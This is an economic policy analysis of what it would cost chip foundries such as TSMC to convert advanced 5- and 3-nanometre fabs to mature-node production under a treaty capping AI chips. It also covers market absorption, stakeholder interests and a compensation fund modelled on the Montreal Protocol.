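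Some costs would fall along with revenue. TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Market Business News. UMC, which makes mostly mature-node chips, expects about 35%, according to UDN. If the 5-nanometre line earned TSMC's average margin before conversion and UMC's afterwards, its gross profit would fall from $7.2 billion to $0.6 billion a year. Conversion wouldn't save all of the old production costs, because they include depreciation on machines the owner has already bought. The annual loss therefore lies between the $6.5 billion fall in gross profit and the $9 billion fall in revenue.

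A 50% cut in AI chip production would free 64,000 to 70,000 wafers a month of capacity across TSMC, about three-quarters of it at 3 nanometres. Converting all of that capacity would cost TSMC $14 billion to $15 billion a year in wafer revenue, or 7% to 8% of sales at the current rate. With a 90% cut, the loss would be $25 billion to $27 billion, or 13% to 15%. These totals exclude TSMC's packaging work for AI chips. They also assume that the remaining advanced lines stay full at today's prices, which is optimistic because TSMC's ability to raise prices depends on AI orders.

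### Conversion costs and machines not yet paid off

Texas Instruments' plans suggest that converting a fab costs between a third and three-fifths as much as building one. Based on Nexchip's budget, converting a fab that makes 50,000 wafers a month would cost $1.5 billion to $2.7 billion, or two to four months of the revenue lost on a 5-nanometre line. This estimate is rough because Nexchip builds in China, where costs are lower, and because power chips would need more new equipment than 28-nanometre logic.

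The machines the owner gives up are worth much more, at least when they are new. TSMC first budgeted $12 billion for a 20,000-wafer fab in Arizona, so 50,000 wafers' worth of 5-nanometre capacity cost about $30 billion. At the 80% share that Patel and Ahmad estimate, $24 billion of that is equipment. TSMC writes off its machines over five years, so the amount it has not yet recovered after t years is

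U = E × (1 − t/5)

where E is the original cost of the equipment. After two and a half years, $12 billion remains, and after five years nothing does. Conversion would strand only part of U, since the mature-node line would still use many of the machines.

The oldest 5-nanometre lines began production in 2020, so they are already paid off. According to an analyst in TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026), the first 3-nanometre equipment will probably be paid off by 2027. An owner would rather convert the old lines and keep the new ones for whatever advanced work the agreement allowed. But paid-off lines are also the most profitable. TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, told analysts in April that gross margins after full depreciation are "generally very high". If compensation covered only unrecovered equipment costs, the owner would get nothing for these lines.

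Paid-off machines also make mature-node production viable in expensive places. TSMC has been moving old equipment from Taiwan to its first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, and TechSoda expects the fab to break even sooner as a result. A converted fab would have the same advantage if its owner did not try to recover the cost of the original advanced machines from mature-node chips.

### Losses of chip designers and cloud companies

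Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,000 each. A 5-nanometre wafer produces about 39 working H100 dies at the 60% yield used earlier. Once packaged, they would sell for about $1.2 million, and the fab would receive $18,000 for the wafer, or 1.5% of that. The price also covers memory, packaging and design, and it would fall if Nvidia sold many more accelerators.

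A more cautious estimate uses newer accelerators. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply six Rubins per 3-nanometre wafer. Even if a Rubin sold for no more than an H100, the six would sell for about $190,000, more than eight times the price of the wafer. Losing 50,000 such wafers a month would reduce accelerator sales by at least $110 billion a year, about ten times the revenue the fab would lose by converting.

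Cloud companies would lose the income from renting out the accelerators. At an assumed $2 an hour and 70% use, one H100 earns about $12,000 a year, or roughly twice its purchase price over five years. This overlaps with the designers' loss, because cloud companies use the rent to pay for the chips. Unlike Nvidia, cloud companies would have a partial hedge, because they already own many accelerators. A limit on new ones could make these more valuable if the agreement still let customers use them. The MIRI draft's ban on large training runs would also remove some of the demand for accelerators.

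Chip designers would press for compensation too, and some would already have paid the foundry for orders. TSMC reportedly now asks customers to pay cash for orders above their credit limit (TechSpot, *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year*, 2026). If the treaty cancelled those orders, the customers would claim refunds.

### Could the market absorb the output?

Demand for mature-node chips recovered quickly in 2026. In autumn 2025, PhoneArena reported that lines at 28, 40, 65 and 90 nanometres were underused. A year later, according to UDN, the market research firm Sigmaintell estimated that foundries were using 91% of their mature-node capacity and expected prices to rise by another 4% to 8% in the first quarter of 2027. TechSpot reports that TrendForce forecasts price increases of 5% to 20% over 2027, with the steepest for 8-inch wafers.

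Some of the shortage comes from foundries leaving the business. Global 8-inch foundry capacity is shrinking by 6% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, by Sigmaintell's count. TSMC raised 8-inch prices for small customers to encourage them to leave, and Samsung stopped taking new ones, according to Counterpoint Research's *Foundry Monthly Intelligence Report April 2026* (2026). TSMC is also consolidating older 12-inch lines and has sent customers last-order notices, according to TrendForce's *Foundry Market Bulletin* (2026). The companies with the most advanced capacity to convert are therefore giving up the products they would be asked to make under a treaty.

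AI demand accounts for much of the rest. Chen (2026) reported in *AI hands foundries pricing power* that this demand had spread from processors to power-management chips and other supporting parts, tightening capacity on 8-inch lines as well as advanced ones. Each AI processor needs many such chips. Suppliers told UDN in September that the recovery came from AI data centres, not just from phone and laptop makers restocking. A limit on AI chips would therefore weaken demand for mature-node chips just as converted fabs began to supply more of them.

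Converting all the capacity freed by a 90% cut would add 115,000 to 126,000 12-inch wafers a month to the market, or about 1% of world capacity at 8 nanometres and coarser. SEMI, the industry's trade association, forecast in January 2025 that this world capacity would be about 29 million wafers a month that year, measured in 8-inch wafers, which equals about 12.9 million 12-inch wafers. SEMI's total includes memory, so the share of mature logic, analog and power capacity would be higher, perhaps 2%.

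Conversion would add a much larger share to supply if every converted fab made 28-nanometre chips. The 28-nanometre process brought in 6% of TSMC's wafer revenue at the end of 2025, which at $3,000 a wafer is about 200,000 wafers a month. If TSMC makes between a third and a half of the world's 28-nanometre foundry wafers, a 90% cut would add 19% to 32% to the supply, and a 50% cut would add 11% to 18%. Extra wafers from reused machines could raise these figures by more than half.

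A simple formula gives the new rate of use:

u′ = u × (1 − a) / (1 + x)

where u is the current rate, a the fall in demand caused by the AI limit and x the capacity added. Nobody has published a figure for a, so the table assumes 5%.

| Case | Capacity added | Use of capacity afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Converted fabs spread across all mature products | 2% | 85% |
| All converted fabs make 28 nm chips | 25% | 69% |

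At 85%, foundries would lose some of their recent price increases but could stay profitable. At 69%, they would compete for orders by cutting prices. The converted fabs would be among the worst placed because they would have no established customers.

The treaty body could therefore improve the economics by approving different products for different fabs. Based on current demand, power-management chips look like the best option. Sigmaintell reports the tightest supply at 55 and 90 nanometres and in high-voltage power chips for AI servers, whereas 28-nanometre prices were flat in the last quarter of 2026. A fab that makes power-management chips at 65 or 90 nanometres can also do without immersion scanners, which suits inspectors. However, this part of the market depends most on AI data centres. An agreement that capped AI chips at the current level would preserve much of this demand, but a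 90% cut would not.

### China's expansion and American tariffs

Converted fabs would also compete with new Chinese ones. China had about 30% of the world's logic chip capacity in 2024 and was on course for 39% by 2027, according to *Winning the Next Phase of the Chip War*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo. The memo also cites an estimate that Chinese chips were 20% to more than 30% cheaper than foreign equivalents in 2022 and 2023. Matching a 25% discount would cut a converted fab's revenue on 50,000 wafers a month from $1.8 billion to $1.35 billion a year.

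Chinese foundries are not currently discounting heavily. SMIC and Hua Hong have raised prices, according to TrendForce's *SMIC, Hua Hong Reportedly Lift Prices Amid AI-Driven Capacity Shifts* (2026), and both have been running at or near full capacity. TrendForce's *Mature Foundry Rebounds* describes orders for display drivers and image sensors moving to Chinese foundries as TSMC withdraws. But Nexchip's new line alone will add about as many wafers as one 50,000-wafer conversion, and foundries that have just spent billions on new lines are likely to cut prices rather than leave them idle.

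American tariffs only partly protect other producers. The United States raised its tariff on Chinese chips from 25% to 50% in January 2025. The original 25% tariff had reduced direct imports of Chinese chips by about 72%, according to the Federation of American Scientists memo. That tariff did not apply to Chinese chips that entered the country inside cars, appliances and other goods, which are probably the majority of those imported. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative concluded a separate investigation into Chinese legacy chips by setting an additional tariff that would start at zero and rise in June 2027 to a rate to be announced later.

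The memo proposes a "component tariff" on any product that contains Chinese chips. This would help converted fabs outside China more, because device makers would have to switch suppliers to avoid it. But it would be hard to combine with the treaty. The MIRI draft depends on the United States and China jointly leading the coalition, and China would be unlikely to accept inspections of its fabs in a deal that shut its chips out of the American market. Purchase commitments might cause less friction, since governments and carmakers could agree to buy a fixed amount from each converted fab for its first few years without restricting anyone else's sales.

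### Conversion compared with the alternatives

The table compares the options for an owner with 50,000 wafers a month at 5 nanometres. The buyout figures run from the unrecovered cost of half-depreciated equipment to five years of gross profit.

| Option | Revenue a year | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips under monitoring | $10.8 billion, but only for wafers within the cap | Inspections |
| Phone and PC chips | $5.4 billion if half full at current prices | New masks and designs |
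| Conversion to 28 nm | $1.8 billion to $2.9 billion | $1.5 billion to $2.7 billion to convert |
| Idling | None | Upkeep, probably hundreds of millions of dollars a year |
| Buyout | None | $12 billion to $36 billion for whoever pays |

Making monitored AI chips is by far the best option for a fab's owner. The MIRI drafters also favour it, within limits, because existing AI services are valuable. In their notes on the If Anyone Builds It website, they say they hope the right to make and own AI chips without facing countermeasures will attract states to the treaty. They are stricter about chipmaking equipment because chips last only a few years but a fab can make them for many, so a state could join, build up its chip industry and then leave. The same worry applies to existing fabs that a cap leaves idle, so the drafters' reasoning supports converting surplus capacity while the rest keeps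 making AI chips.

The market for phone and PC chips is limited, but at current prices an advanced line making them would need to be only 17% full to match the $1.8 billion it would earn from 28-nanometre chips after conversion. If advanced wafer prices halved, it would need to be 33% full. An owner that could find that much permitted advanced work would not choose conversion on revenue alone. The treaty parties would have to require conversion or pay for it, because the longer breakout time it provides has no commercial value to the owner.

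Conversion looks better than idling the line, but not by a comfortable margin. At UMC's 35% margin, the converted line would earn a gross profit of $0.63 billion a year and recover its conversion cost in two and a half to four and a half years. If prices fell by 20%, gross profit would drop to $0.27 billion, and recovery would take five and a half to ten years. An owner that expected the treaty to last only a few years would rather keep the line idle and wait.

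The price of a buyout depends on what the owner is entitled to. An owner would claim the lost profits from AI chips. A government could answer that a plant whose main product is illegal is worth only what it can earn from permitted products, which for this fab would be a few billion dollars. Governments do not usually compensate companies in full for lost profits when they ban a dangerous product, but they may pay more to get a treaty ratified.

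### Who gains and who loses

TSMC has more advanced capacity to lose than any other company, but it could recover some of the loss through higher prices. Under a 50% cap, the remaining AI chips would be scarce, and TSMC would still make nearly all of them. It would also save on construction. According to its July call, TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on new capacity and equipment in 2026, 70% to 80% of it on advanced processes. Cancelling most of that would save more cash in the first years than even a 90% cut would cost, although shareholders would lose the growth they had paid for.

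Taiwan's government would have further reasons to object. Many Taiwanese believe that other countries are more likely to defend the island because they depend on its advanced chips. Capacity at 28 nanometres would not give them the same reason, because it exists elsewhere. Inspections would also be delicate, because China claims Taiwan and would help to run the treaty body. One precedent for getting around this is the IAEA, which still inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under an arrangement that includes the United States, although Taiwan lost its place in the agency in the early 1970s.

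**Samsung and South Korea.** Samsung's foundry has fewer AI customers than TSMC, so Samsung would lose less by converting its logic lines. TSMC's C.C. Wei said in July that his South Korean competitor was making "a huge amount of money" from memory. South Korea would probably worry less about conversion than about a limit on high-bandwidth memory, which Samsung and SK Hynix both make. The two companies could reduce their losses from such a limit by moving wafers to ordinary memory, though AI data centres buy much of that too.

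**The United States.** Most of the designers and cloud companies that would lose the largest sums are American. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they judge the risk from superintelligence to be worse. Conversion would have some appeal in Washington, because American officials want suppliers outside China and the CHIPS Act put only about a quarter of its $39 billion in subsidies into mature-node chips. But the government persuaded TSMC to invest $265 billion in Arizona, mainly in advanced chips, and would not readily convert those fabs first.

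**China.** A proportional limit would cost China less than Taiwan, since China makes far fewer advanced chips. It would also narrow the American lead, which depends on access to the best accelerators. But China cannot freely buy the best foreign AI chips, and SMIC's 7-nanometre lines are its main domestic source, so Beijing would be reluctant to convert them. Conversion would also create new competitors for Chinese foundries in the mature-node market, where they have expanded most. China would therefore have reason to support a limit on AI chips but resist conversion as the way to carry it out.

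**ASML and the Netherlands.** A limit would end the current boom for ASML and other equipment makers. TSMC's expected equipment needs reached 1.9 times its original estimate by July, and some suppliers now take up to eight months to deliver, according to Tom's Hardware. After a limit, fabs would cancel orders and sell surplus scanners, which would compete with new ones. ASML could earn some money removing, storing and maintaining EUV machines for the treaty body, but not enough to replace the lost sales. Because no fab can install an EUV scanner, or maintain one for long, without ASML, the Dutch government would have great influence over how the agreement worked.

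**Carmakers and device makers** would gain from conversion. The consulting firm AlixPartners estimated that the 2021 chip shortage cost carmakers $210 billion in sales. Small chip designers have a similar interest. TechSpot reports that some in Taiwan expect the 2027 price increases to cut their gross margins by four to five percentage points and may abandon low-end products. These companies would benefit only if converted fabs offered prices and processes they could use, and carmakers would still need about a year to approve each chip.

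**Existing mature-node producers.** UMC, Vanguard, Powerchip, GlobalFoundries and their Chinese rivals would oppose conversion most strongly, because they have finally gained some power over prices. UMC spends $65 for every $100 of sales, a 35% margin. If converted fabs pushed prices down by 10%, that margin would fall to 28%, and a 20% drop would cut it to 19%. If governments paid for the conversions, producers could also ask for countervailing duties, which are tariffs that offset foreign subsidies. American law allows these when subsidised imports harm a domestic industry, so a treaty would need to exempt converted fabs or limit what they could sell.

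### The Montreal Protocol's fund for converting factories

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 aimed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs used in refrigerators and foam. Developing countries argued that they could not afford to convert their factories, and in 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. Richer countries have since contributed more than $4 billion, and the parties set a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026. A committee of seven members from developed countries and seven from developing countries approves the spending.

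The fund pays "incremental costs", the extra expense a company bears because of the phase-out. The parties' list of these costs includes new equipment, patents, training, retiring capacity early or leaving it idle and, for a limited time, higher running costs. The fund paid producers to close as well as users to convert. In 1999 its committee approved $150 million for ending China's CFC production and $82 million for India's. In 2013 it agreed to pay China up to $385 million to eliminate its production of HCFCs, a later group of chemicals, by 2030.

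Several of its rules concern equipment, and most of them would suit fabs:

- The fund does not pay to convert capacity installed after a cut-off date, which for CFCs was 25 July 1995. Without such a date, companies could build plants in order to be paid for closing them. TSMC is building 20 fabs, according to Hardwareluxx, so a fab treaty would need an early date and a special rule for sites already under construction.
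- Companies must destroy the equipment they replace or make it unusable. For a fab, this would apply to the EUV scanners and any surplus immersion scanners.
- The fund does not pay for avoidable upgrades, and it expects a company to contribute when its old machines were near the end of their lives. A fab owner could similarly claim for new dry scanners but not for extra capacity, and would receive little for machines it had already written off.
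- Grants are smaller for factories that companies from developed countries partly own.

The last rule shows why fabs would need a different kind of fund. The Multilateral Fund moves money from rich countries to poor ones, but nearly all advanced fabs are in rich economies or China. Its entire three-year budget would also replace only about six weeks of the revenue lost by one 50,000-wafer conversion. The same money could instead cover a third to two-thirds of the cost of converting that fab, so a similar fund could help with new equipment but not with lost income.

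The buyers of permitted AI chips could pay instead. If a treaty cut AI chip production by a share c, the levy on each remaining AI wafer that would replace all the revenue lost through conversion is

levy = c / (1 − c) × (P_a − P_m)

The average price of AI wafers is about $21,000, since three-quarters of them are at 3 nanometres, so P_a − P_m is about $18,000.

| Cut in AI chips | Levy on each remaining wafer | Share of the $190,000 that its chips sell for |
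|---|---|---|
| 50% | $18,000 | About 10% |
| 75% | $54,000 | About 30% |
| 90% | $162,000 | About 85% |

After a 50% cut, the industry could fully compensate fab owners without taxpayer money. After a 90% cut, it probably could not, although scarcity would raise the price of the remaining accelerators. Paying only for the conversion work would cost much less. After a 50% cut, a levy of $1,000 per wafer would raise about $800 million a year and cover the cost of that work within about five years.

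The ozone fund also shows that paying factories does not guarantee compliance. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2010. A 2019 study traced 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. China tightened enforcement, and emissions fell again. The fund had paid for the closure of registered producers, but some foam makers still wanted the cheaper chemical, and illegal producers supplied it. Buyers of AI chips would have much more money to spend than foam makers did.

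China received its payments for ending CFC production in annual instalments that depended on audits. A fab fund should pay owners the same way, so that payments would stop at the first confirmed violation. An owner that had received a single grant at conversion would have no further payments to lose by returning to AI chips.
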